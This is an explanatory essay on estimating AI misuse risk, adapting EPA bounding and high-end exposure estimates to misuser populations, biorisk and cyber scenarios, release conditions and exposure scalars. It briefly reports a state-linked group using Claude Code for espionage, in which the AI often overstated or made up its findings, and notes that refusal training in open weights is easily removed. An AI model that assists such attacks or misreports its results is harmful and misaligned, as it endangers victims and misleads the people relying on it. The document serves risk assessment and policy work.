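# Choosing a worst-case user population for AI misuse risk, and adding up the risk across deployments

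## What a misuse estimate has to count

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks or run a fraud. Developers and regulators estimate the risk of misuse when they decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Much of their evidence comes from capability tests, in which evaluators give the model a set of tasks and record which ones it completes. These tests measure what the model could help someone do, but not how many people would try, how they would get access to the model, or how much harm their attempts would cause in total once many systems are in use.

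Before a release, nobody knows those numbers well. An assessor can still assume a population of misusers and a set of access routes bad enough that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed the estimate. Environmental health agencies have long assessed pollutants this way and call the result a bounding estimate. The practice is new in AI, where "bounding exposed population" is not a settled term. AI risk assessments still mostly stop at capability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but do not measure the risk itself.

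### Attempts, success and damage

In an invented case, evaluators find that a certain kind of extortion attack on companies succeeds 2% of the time unaided and 10% with a new model's help. Each success costs the victims $5 million on average. If the developer sells access only to vetted businesses, people inside those businesses will make 20 attempts a year. If it opens the model to the public, there will be 2,000 attempts a year. Without the model, the same people would make the same attempts but succeed less often.

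| | Vetted businesses | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm without the model (2% succeed) | $2 million | $200 million |
| Expected harm with the model (10% succeed) | $10 million | $1,000 million |
| Difference | $8 million | $800 million |

The capability result is identical in both columns, and the risk differs by a factor of one hundred. Each figure for expected harm is the product of three numbers:

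expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of serious attempts in a year to cause the harm in question, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage per success. N × P is the expected number of successes a year, which with the model's help is 2 among the vetted businesses and 200 among the public. For a rare catastrophe, N × P is far below one, so it is close to the probability that at least one attempt succeeds that year, provided the attempts do not tend to succeed or fail together.

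Murray and colleagues use the same product in their risk models, multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence is completed and by the size of the harm. For misuse, they also split N into the number of actors and the number of attempts each actor makes per year, because AI can affect the two separately. It may give more people a reason to attack, and it may let each attacker work faster. They contrast their approach with the formula in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. That formula still depends on the population, because an assessor can hardly estimate the probability that someone misuses a capability without some idea of how many people have the chance.

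The "without the model" row in the table is the baseline risk, meaning the risk that would exist in the absence of the AI system or systems under assessment. Murray and colleagues estimate it first, from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and only then ask what AI adds. The addition is the uplift. (They call it marginal risk, a term better kept for something narrower: the risk one model adds when everything else is already available.)

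Uplift can come from a rise in any of the three factors, though in the table only P rises. Suppose the public release also leads 1,000 less skilled people to make one attempt each, and only 4% of them succeed even with the model's help. These attempts add 1,000 × 0.04 × $5 million, or $200 million a year, all of which is uplift because these people would have done nothing without the model. Applying the 10% success rate to all 3,000 attempts would overstate the total by $300 million. This is why an assessor usually sorts actors into tiers of skill and resources, computes N × P × h for each tier and adds the results. Damage per success can also rise, for instance if a model helps an extortionist demand a larger ransom.

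### Two exposed populations

The term "exposed population" comes from the study of pollutants. At a contaminated site, the people who come into contact with the chemical are also the people it harms. With AI misuse, the people who have access to the model and could misuse it are a different group from the people their misuse could harm. Fifty researchers with access to an unreleased model might put a whole city at risk, so an assessor who reports the model's "exposed population" without saying which group she means could be off by a factor of many thousands.

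From here on, "exposed population" means the people with access who could misuse the model. The actor population is the subset the assessor assumes is able and willing to attempt a given misuse. The estimate uses h to account for the people who could be harmed.

The concept of an exposure pathway needs a similar adjustment. In its 1989 guidance for Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts a pathway as complete only if there is a source, a point where people can contact the chemical, and a route by which it enters the body. For misuse, the pathway runs from a form of access to the model, through an actor's attempt, to the people harmed, and it adds nothing to the estimate if any of these links is missing.

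### Bounding, high-end and best estimates

EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) defines a bounding estimate as one that is higher than the highest exposure anticipated for any individual or group. EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992), which EPA has since replaced, explains more fully how to make one. The assessor picks values for the exposure equation that together give a result above anything she expects in the real population. In the extreme version, the "theoretical upper bounding estimate", she uses the highest concentration, the highest intake and the lowest body weight together.

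A high-end estimate is different, though people often confuse the two. It describes real people near the top of the range. In the 1992 edition, EPA placed it conceptually above the 90th percentile of the population but no higher than the person with the highest exposure. Setting every factor to its maximum is therefore the wrong way to get a high-end estimate, because the combination would probably describe nobody. The same edition's glossary defines the maximally exposed individual as the single person with the highest exposure in a given population, but EPA cautioned that assessors had also used the phrase for worst cases and bounding estimates. By 2019, EPA was using the phrase more loosely, for the uppermost part of the high-end range.

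Assessors of Superfund sites used to calculate, in most cases, one average exposure and one upper bound. EPA objected that the upper bound could lie outside the range of possible exposures, while the average fell below what much of the population might experience. It introduced a single figure, the reasonable maximum exposure, which is well above the average but still possible. EPA defines it as "the highest exposure that is reasonably expected to occur at a site".

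Radiation protection has its own version, the "representative person" used by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an advisory body. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) describes this as someone whose dose represents the doses of the most highly exposed members of a group, "excluding extreme habits". The concept does not give a strict bound. While its task group was still developing the concept, ICRP (2004) described the goal as keeping the vast majority of the public below its dose criteria and accepted that a limited number of people could exceed them.

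These distinctions matter because readers can't tell from a number alone what kind of estimate it is. In a text that the National Academies reprinted, the EPA recalled that many readers had compared a one-in-a-million risk for an average person with a one-in-a-million risk for the most exposed person, as if the two were equally serious. Readers could misread AI risk estimates in the same way. "Expected harm of $300 million a year" may be the value an assessor thinks most likely, or it may be a figure she chose because she doubts that the true harm could be so high.

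EPA's terms need one adjustment to fit misuse. EPA's percentiles rank people, because some residents drink more of the contaminated water than others, and more research would not change that. EPA calls these differences variability and distinguishes them from uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. The expected harm from a deployment is a single total, so there are no individuals to rank. A high-end misuse estimate is instead high within the assessor's own range of uncertainty. She thinks the true total could plausibly be that large, but gives it perhaps a one-in-ten chance of being larger. A bounding estimate lies above the values she finds plausible.

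### What a high estimate can settle

A bounding estimate, which is deliberately high, can save work. If it falls below the level that would cause concern, the true value does too, and the assessor can stop. If it falls above that level, she has learned almost nothing about the true value, which could still be above or below the level. In 1992, EPA firmly stated that a bounding estimate can eliminate a pathway from further study but cannot establish that the pathway is significant, and certainly cannot serve as an estimate of actual exposure.

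For the vetted businesses, the best estimate of harm with the model was $10 million a year. In this example, the acceptable limit is $100 million. (Whoever manages the risk sets this limit, called a risk threshold.) For a first pass, the assessor assumes 100 attempts, a 30% success rate and $10 million of damage per success, which gives $300 million, three times the limit. She has raised the three factors only five-fold, three-fold and two-fold, but together these increases multiply her best estimate by thirty. EPA's assessors know well that several cautious assumptions multiplied together are more cautious than any one of them and can produce an unrealistic estimate.

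So the assessor refines her estimate. EPA recommends a sensitivity analysis at this stage, which means varying the inputs to find the ones that affect the result most, and then refining those. Suppose the developer's records show that only 30 people hold accounts with the features the attack would need, and that nobody could make more than one serious attempt a year. With N at 30, the bound drops to $90 million. The deployment passes, and the assessor doesn't need to improve her rough estimates of P and h.

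A deployment with a bound of $90 million passes a $100 million limit when assessed alone, but two such deployments would have a combined bound of $180 million. EPA anticipated this problem in a footnote that allows an assessor to dismiss a pathway as insignificant if it is tiny compared with the others, or if it is so far below the level of concern that it would stay trivial even after adding the others. A $90 million bound meets neither condition once other deployments count towards the same limit.

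An assessor setting an upper limit on uplift should also use a low estimate of the baseline, which is what criminals can already do without the model. Uplift is the model's contribution beyond that baseline, so a baseline set too high makes the contribution look smaller. The resulting estimate can then be too low even if every other assumption is conservative.

### Where the comparison with pollution fails

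EPA remarks in its 1992 glossary that exposure to chemicals is "usually inadvertent", but a misuser seeks out the exposure. This undermines some of the reasoning that works for pollutants. ICRP can reasonably leave out people with extreme habits when it chooses a representative person, but an assessor of misuse has to include the one user in a million with extreme intentions, because the estimate is meant to count such users.

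People's choices can also make the factors in the estimate depend on each other. In an example from EPA, someone painting a room may leave early or breathe less deeply if the fumes become strong enough, so a calculation that treats concentration and duration as independent will overstate the worst exposures. The agency thought high concentration was far less likely to lengthen exposure, because people protect themselves. Misuse should follow this second pattern, because a more capable model makes each attempt more likely to succeed and so attracts more attempts. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be weak, drawing 10 attempts with a 10% success rate, or strong, drawing 100 attempts with a 50% success rate. She should expect 25.5 successes, but if she averages the number of attempts (N) and the success rate (P) separately and then multiplies them, she gets 16.5. This mistake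 makes a best estimate too low, though an upper bound that sets every factor high still holds.

Unlike a chemical passing through a filter, actors also adapt to safeguards. People who are refused by an AI system may try another approach, so a success rate measured in testing can go out of date even if the safeguards don't change. N also depends partly on the rest of the market, because when one developer closes a pathway, some of the attempts move to a competitor. Total risk then falls by less than that developer's own estimate would suggest.

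The model itself may change too. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new releases can change how an AI system behaves, whereas traditional engineered systems follow fixed physics and hard-coded rules. They recommend estimating risk in coarse bands, each spanning roughly a factor of ten, rather than giving precise probabilities that the evidence cannot support.

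The most serious difference for bounding is that most factors in a misuse estimate have no obvious ceiling. In an exposure estimate, the time someone spends in a contaminated house cannot exceed 24 hours a day. EPA's theoretical upper bound is certain to exceed every real exposure only if the assessor knows the limits of its inputs, and of the three factors in a misuse estimate, only P has an obvious limit, at 100%. Data on past harm from AI are also scarce. Murray and colleagues allow an exception for biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk so far, though a record made with older models is weak evidence about newer ones. A misuse bound is thus a judgement that the truth is very unlikely to be higher. It is weaker than the bound a toxicologist can sometimes prove, and it holds only for the actors, safeguards and competing products that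 the assessor considered at the time.

The assessor chooses the population first, because the choice of actors affects all three factors, and then determines how those actors could reach the model. Tests with people who stand in for the actors provide evidence about P. With that evidence, she can estimate the risk of one deployment, combine it with the estimates for others, and compare the total with a limit. After release, she revises the estimate as records of real use come in and as actors respond to what the developer has done.

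## Choosing the actors to assume

An assessor cannot model every possible misuser, so she has to decide which ones to include. Murray and colleagues start by listing the actors who might misuse a model, the targets those actors might attack, and the types of attack, which they call "vectors". Each combination of actor, target and vector is a possible scenario, and the assessor discards combinations until few enough remain to model in detail.

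### Listing and pruning scenarios

For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues take their actors from a scale developed at RAND, a US research institute. It runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states. They take the targets from government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as healthcare and energy, and the attack types from a dataset of real incidents. Combining actors, targets and attack types gives 560 scenarios, which is what five actor levels, sixteen sectors and seven attack types would produce.

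They narrow this set by favouring scenarios that have been common in the past and dropping unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. From the rest, they choose scenarios in which AI could help the actor do something better, do more of it, or carry out an attack that nobody could carry out before.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) worked through the lists with four security experts in a companion report on cyber attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and ended up with nine scenarios. These range from phishing by hobbyists and data theft by slightly more skilled criminals, through attacks by ransomware gangs, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. Four of the scenarios form two pairs. In each pair, the same kind of attacker faces a small target in one scenario and a large one in the other, to show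 whether AI helps attackers take on better-defended victims.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours historically common scenarios. It could miss a new kind of actor attacking a new kind of target by a new method, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. They think this is acceptable over the next twelve months because novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk during that period.

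That defence is reasonable for a best estimate but weaker for an upper bound, because the total excludes the risk from any scenario the assessor leaves out. Judgements of plausibility can also go out of date. Hobbyists leave well-guarded targets alone largely because they lack the skill to attack them, and a capable model might supply that skill. None of the nine scenarios has a hobbyist attacking infrastructure.

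A safer way to discard rare scenarios is to use the EPA's rule that a deliberately high estimate can eliminate a pathway. The assessor makes a high estimate of the harm each scenario could add, and drops the scenario only if that estimate is trivial. She also has to add up the estimates for the scenarios she drops. If she drops 500 that could each add as much as $100,000 a year, together they could add $50 million, half of the $100 million limit in the earlier example.

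### The actors in company frameworks

AI developers have already chosen some actors in the safety frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using in July 2026. The companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons describe the people a model might help as follows.

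| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "Novice" actors | An expert, or the model working without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | None published |

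Anterola and colleagues match all three lower thresholds to a novice with basic scientific training, and the higher thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI to a team of experts with doctorates and access to a laboratory. None of these thresholds covers state weapons programmes.

They warn that the companies agree only in their wording, and even that wording could describe very different populations. Anthropic and OpenAI sort actors by skill, while Google DeepMind sorts them by resources. A rich person with no scientific training is a novice but may not be "low to medium resourced", while a poor virologist fits that description but is not a novice. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold, and that it will probably revise the wording of its thresholds.

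The frameworks give an assessor less guidance on cyber security. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in the version that Anterola and colleagues quote. OpenAI's two thresholds describe what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's threshold describes a level of additional harm. None of the three companies specifies who the attacker is, so the assessor has to choose the population.

### From a population to a number of attempts

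Once she has chosen her actors, the assessor needs to know how many attempts they would make. She can start with the number of people who have the means and narrow it down in stages. Righetti (2025) does this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for epidemics started by "lone wolves", whom he defines as individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

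Righetti estimates how many people in the world have both a given level of education and the money for the equipment. He then estimates what share of them would try to make a virus in a given year, what share could make one, what share would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and how often a released virus would start an epidemic. He does this for a world without further help from AI, and again for a world with a hypothetical future AI system that lets an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps with planning.

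The table rearranges his central estimates to fit the N × P × h formula. Arrows show the change brought by AI.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year (N) | 0.045 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
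| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Release would start an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected epidemics per 1,000 years | 1.2 → 2.4 | 0.4 → 8.7 | 0.1 → 2.6 |

P is the product of the three percentages in each column. The bottom row adds up to 1.7 epidemics per 1,000 years without AI and 13.8 with it. Righetti's own simulations, which use full ranges in place of these rounded values, give 1.5 and 10.5. (His summary table labels the 67% and 33% as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. He defines the parameter as a success rate, though, and that reading comes closer to his simulated results.)

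Intent accounts for nearly all of the narrowing. About 220 million people have the means, but on these figures only two or three of them make a serious attempt each year. The estimate of intent is also among those with the least evidence. Righetti rates the evidence on the number of people as high and the evidence on intent as low, and says national security agencies may hold private data. If the true rates of intent are ten times higher than estimated, the risk is also ten times higher.

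An assessor also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Righetti counts someone as trying if they put in at least a month of effort. He estimates that about a third of those people would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. P therefore has to apply to a group in which most people give up early. The assessor would overstate the risk if she multiplied an N that counts everyone who lasts a month by a P taken from an unusually determined group, including a group of trial volunteers.

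This funnel leaves out how many people could get access to the model, because Righetti assesses what a capability would do in the world at large. For a single deployment, the assessor has to add that stage. If only one in ten people in each group could use the model, and those people were no more likely than anyone else to have harmful intentions, AI would add 1.2 epidemics per 1,000 years instead of 12. The second condition is doubtful, because people with harmful intentions have a reason to seek access. A cautious assessor would therefore assume that everyone who intends to attack can get the model, unless she has evidence that they cannot.

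### Which actors add the most risk

An assessor of AI misuse is usually interested in uplift, so the most capable actor may not be the right worst case. A state weapons programme can do more damage than a lone graduate, but if it would succeed nine times out of ten without the model, the model can improve its chances only a little. Righetti concentrates on lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference.

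In his figures, AI changes which group poses the highest risk. Without AI, the PhDs account for about 70% of expected epidemics, even though they make fewer than 2% of the attempts. With AI, the science graduates account for 63%. They also account for 69% of the uplift, compared with 10% for the PhDs. The PhDs' lead without AI depends on reading the obstacle figures as success rates. On the opposite reading, the graduates would already be slightly ahead without AI, and AI would widen their lead.

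*Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), one of the works on which Righetti builds his model, explains why this can happen. It treats an attack as a series of steps that an actor must complete, and assumes that there are many weak actors and few powerful ones. When there are many steps, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, because weak actors almost never complete them all. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

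A simple example shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose 10 powerful actors complete each step of a task 90% of the time and 10,000 weak actors complete each step 30% of the time. With ten steps, the expected number of successes is 3.5 for the powerful actors as a group and 0.06 for the weak actors. With four steps, it is 6.6 for the powerful actors and 81 for the weak actors. An AI system that makes six of the ten steps trivial would have the same effect as cutting the task from ten steps to four. However, Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. A model that helps with every step except the hardest would therefore change much less.

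Researchers disagree about whether lack of skill stops weak actors. Biosecurity experts often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and cannot easily learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments which rely on this barrier are flawed. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes acquire difficult skills, but it is weak evidence of how often people try and fail. An assessor who wants a bound should not assign a group a success rate of zero merely because its members lack laboratory training.

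Evidence from cyber security gives less support to the idea that novices gain most from AI. Across nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. Their estimates came mostly from language models prompted to act as security experts, and they describe the results as illustrative. Anterola and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 73% of the added cyber harm in their model to the two least skilled of five tiers of attacker. This adds little support for the idea, because they chose how to divide the baseline harm between tiers and say that the lower tiers' dominance is a modelling choice. They also judge that AI for defenders is most mature against the common crimes these tiers commit, which could cancel some of the harm.

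Assuming a large number of novices also doesn't account for everything experts might do. Righetti leaves out organised groups and states, so he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk. A few expert teams could matter more than millions of novices if AI helped them cause far greater damage per attack, which is the concern behind Anthropic's higher threshold. An assessor should therefore keep every tier she hasn't been able to rule out. One tier will often account for most of the total risk, but she can't safely guess which one beforehand.

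### Past attacks and potential attackers

One way to estimate how many people will attempt an attack is to count past attacks and adjust for what has changed. The other is to count everyone who could try, as Righetti does, and multiply by a rate of intent. For rare catastrophes, the two methods can give very different impressions. No lone actor has ever caused an epidemic, but more than 200 million people have the means to attempt it.

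The case for relying on history is that it already reflects everything that stops people, including obstacles the assessor has not thought of. If she instead starts from 200 million people, her answer depends on a rate of perhaps one in a hundred million, which nobody can observe directly. It would also be a mistake to count every would-be mass murderer as a would-be bioterrorist, because most violent people have easier options. Righetti suggests that many potential attackers are unwilling to spend long on biological weapons because they could use conventional explosives.

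The case against relying on past attackers is that they were limited by what they could do at the time. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources, and that the risk of AI-enabled bioterrorism depends on whom the tools help most. If AI tools help people like these shooters, the small number of people who have attempted biological attacks is a poor guide to how many will attempt them in future.

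A clean record also rules out only fairly high probabilities. If the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone actor were 5.8%, there would still be a 5% chance of going fifty years without one. Righetti's estimates are about 1% with AI and 0.15% without it. Both are well below 5.8%, so fifty years without such an epidemic would be consistent with either.

Even where attacks are common, records can miss most of them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Anterola and colleagues compare this with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different areas and kinds of cost, but an assessor who used the reported losses as a global baseline could underestimate the cost of cybercrime by a factor of thirty.

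The two methods work best as checks on each other. Righetti's rates of intent imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, even without AI. An assessor can check this against police records and published case studies. If they show almost no attempts, either his rates are too high or most attempts fail without anyone noticing. She would weigh both explanations in a best estimate, but in a bounding estimate she would keep his higher rate unless she had good reason to believe the authorities would have discovered the attempts.

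### How caution compounds

Multiplying cautious values together, as in the earlier example, gives a more cautious result than any one of them. To see how much more, suppose that N, P and h are independent and equally uncertain, and that an assessor's uncertainty about each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve. (This is only an approximation for P, since a probability cannot exceed one.) She sets each factor at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale.

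Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the product is 3 × 1.645 of these standard deviations above the middle. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 times as large as that of one factor, because independent errors partly cancel out. Measured against its own spread, the product is therefore

3 × 1.645 / √3 = 2.85

standard deviations above the middle. This puts it near the 99.8th percentile. She meant to leave a one-in-twenty chance of being too low and has left about one in 450.

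The difference in the estimate can be large. If each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 1,000 times the median of the product. The product's true 95th percentile is only 54 times its median. To get that figure, she would have to set each factor at about its 83rd percentile.

The same thing happens with Righetti's figures. For the scenario with AI, the upper ends of his 90% ranges are a 12.75% annual probability of an epidemic and 10 million deaths if one occurs. Multiplying them gives 1.275 million expected deaths a year. When he simulates the whole model, the upper end of his range for expected deaths is 305,000, less than a quarter of that product.

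The calculation changes if the factors are not independent. If they always rise and fall together, setting each at its 95th percentile gives exactly the 95th percentile of the product. For misuse, the factors are probably partly correlated, since a more capable model tends to raise both N and P. Murray and colleagues note that their method does not yet capture this link.

In practice, some factors are also more uncertain than others. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about a ransomware scenario, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This suggests applying most of the caution to N and h, and choosing less extreme values for P.

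### Stating two populations

Readers can't tell from a single number how cautious it is, so an assessor should state two populations. The central population reflects her best judgement, and the bounding population is as large and hostile as she thinks it could conceivably be. For each, she should say who is included, how many attempts they would make, and why.

With Righetti's figures, the central population would make about 5 attempts a year with AI. For the bounding population, the assessor might assume that everyone with the means is as likely to try as the PhDs, who have by far the highest rate of intent, and keep everything else the same.

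| With AI | Central population | Bounding population |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 220 million | 220 million |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.02 to 0.3, depending on group | 0.3 |
| Attempts per year | 5 | 66 |
| Expected epidemics per 1,000 years | 14 | 86 |

Attempts rise thirteen-fold but expected epidemics only six-fold, because most of the extra attempts come from people who are unlikely to succeed. If the assessor had also given everyone the PhDs' success rate, she would have got about 3,500 epidemics per 1,000 years, or more than three a year. That figure applies to a world in which 220 million people have the skills of a trained biologist, so it would not help anyone decide whether to release a model.

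Even so, the risk could be higher than 86 epidemics per 1,000 years. Righetti's range extends to 12.75% a year, or about 128 per 1,000 years, because he is also uncertain about how often attempts would succeed. A bounding population limits only one source of error, so the assessor still has to allow for the others when she calculates the deployment's risk.

### When one actor can make many attempts

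Counting people works as long as each person can make only a few attempts, but automation weakens that assumption. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.

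GTG-1002 counts as one actor, but the number of attempts it made depends on what h measures. Its campaign was about thirty attempts if h is the damage to one organisation, or one attempt if h is the damage from a whole campaign. The assessor can use either definition but has to use the same one for all three factors.

If the operators' working hours had been the only limit, handing 80 to 90% of those hours to the AI would have allowed five to ten times as many attempts. This is a rough estimate, because the reported percentage is a share of tactical work, not of hours. Anthropic also reported that the AI often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators could not simply trust its results.

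The case also complicates the argument that capable actors gain little from AI. A state-sponsored group may already have the skills it needs, but with AI it can use them against more targets at once. An assessor who considered only whether the group learned anything new from the model would miss this uplift.

Anterola and colleagues recognise the problem in their own model, which calculates the extra attacks made possible by AI as a fraction of the existing number. If AI systems could run whole attacks unaided, the number of attacks might depend on what the systems can do, and hardly at all on how many people want to attack. The model would then underestimate the number of attacks. The problem is less acute for biological weapons because AI has less effect on the physical barriers at some stages of an attack, so counts of potential attackers should remain useful there for longer.

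Where automation is possible, the assessor can estimate attempts per actor from whichever resource would run out first. Suppose a group has four operators who can each make 500 decisions a year, and every attempt needs five decisions. The operators would have time for 400 attempts. If each attempt also costs $1,000 in computing and the group has $200,000 to spend, it can afford only 200. Both limits loosen as models improve, because attempts need fewer decisions and computing gets cheaper. The developer might impose a tighter limit by closing the group's accounts after 50 attempts, but this would cap the group's N at 50 only if the group cannot open new accounts or switch to a model it runs on its own computers.

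## Choosing the access routes to assume

After choosing the actors, the assessor has to work out how they could reach the model. She starts with the release condition, the form in which the developer makes the model available.

### Five release conditions

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most leading developers keep them on servers they control, and outsiders send requests through an application programming interface (API). The weights stay with the developer under the first four conditions below, but anyone can download them under the fifth.

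| Release condition | Who can reach the model | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and contractors | Staff checks, logging, security around the weights | Yes |
| Vetted access | Customers who pass checks on identity and purpose | The checks, monitoring, usage limits, bans | Yes, customer by customer |
| Filtered public API | Anyone who signs up | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, bans | Yes, though banned users may sign up again |
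| Public API | Anyone who signs up | The model's own refusals, bans | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Open weights | Anyone who can run a copy or pay someone to host one | Only what the developer trained into the model | No |

Developers have used vetted access for models that are good at hacking. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of the Daybreak Red programme, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to thirteen large US companies, including Apple and JPMorganChase. According to *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (November 2026), an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the aim is to give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before such capabilities spread.

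A developer that controls access can revoke it, but that doesn't undo what the user has already made with the model. The assessor should ask how long a misuser would keep access before the developer noticed, and how much they could do in that time.

Publishing the weights permanently removes most of these options. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026) explains that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, because copies run on private systems it cannot see. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of recent open models.

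### Indirect routes

A release condition describes the access a developer intends to give, but actors may gain access in other ways. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that what a model can do depends partly on the tools and products around it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, a developer can easily miss indirect access.

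Resellers and products built on the model can add the most people to the user population. Suppose a developer vets 200 companies, and one of them builds the model into a product with 50,000 users. The developer has checked the company but not its users, whose requests may all arrive through a single account. If the product passes on the dangerous capability, the population with access to it is at least 50,000, however strict the vetting was. The assessor needs to know what the product lets its users do, who can sign up, and whether the developer can block one user without cutting off the whole company.

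Attackers can also get around vetting by taking over a vetted customer's account, which gives them that customer's permissions. Identity checks don't help because the real customer passed them honestly. Monitoring might still catch the intruder, but this is harder if the customer is a security firm whose normal work resembles an attack. Insiders and front companies cause similar problems. Anterola and colleagues expect the more sophisticated of their five tiers of attacker to use such routes and to buy access through intermediaries.

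Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open model, even if the developer has never released the model. If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, the user population grows by one capable actor. If the thief publishes them, the model becomes an open one.

### The exposure scalar

Anterola and colleagues put numbers on release conditions with what they call an exposure scalar. They set the extra harm from AI under public API access to 1 and express the harm under every other condition relative to it:

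harm under a release condition = exposure scalar × harm under public API access

A scalar of 0.5 means half the harm. Open weights can score above 1 because people can copy the model, train it further, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. For each release condition and type of attack, the scalar has five parts:

scalar = A × C × T × D + L

Roughly, A is the share of actors who get access, C is the share of the model's capability that safeguards leave available to them, T is how heavily they can use the model, and D is the share of misuse that escapes detection. L is leakage, the exposure that bypasses these controls.

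In a hypothetical case, 10% of actors get access, they keep 80% of the capability, usage limits halve what they can do, and monitoring misses a quarter of the misuse. The product is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.01. Adding leakage of 0.005 gives a scalar of 0.015, or 1.5% of the exposure under public access. Better vetting or monitoring could lower the scalar, but not below 0.005, because the formula adds leakage separately. The formula can understate exposure if it uses averages, since actors who are good at passing vetting are probably also good at avoiding detection.

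The paper assigns a scalar to each tier of cyber attacker, from low-skilled criminals in tier 1 to states in tier 5. The last column gives the extra harm per year from a model as capable as Mythos Preview, assuming a baseline of $500 billion a year of cybercrime without AI.

| Release condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
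| Public API | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| Filtered public API | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Each total is the sum of every tier's scalar multiplied by the harm that tier would do under public access. That harm is $26.4 billion for tier 1, $23.25 billion for tier 2, $18 billion for tier 3, and about $0.25 billion for tiers 4 and 5 together. Under vetted access, tier 3 contributes 0.009 × $18 billion, or $0.16 billion, about half the total.

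Vetting works best against the least skilled users. Anterola and colleagues assume that 1% of tier 1 would get through, because low-skilled criminals rarely pass identity checks, but that nearly all of tier 5 would, because states can pose as legitimate customers. Anterola and colleagues also assume that a model at this level hardly helps states, so states still add little to the total risk.

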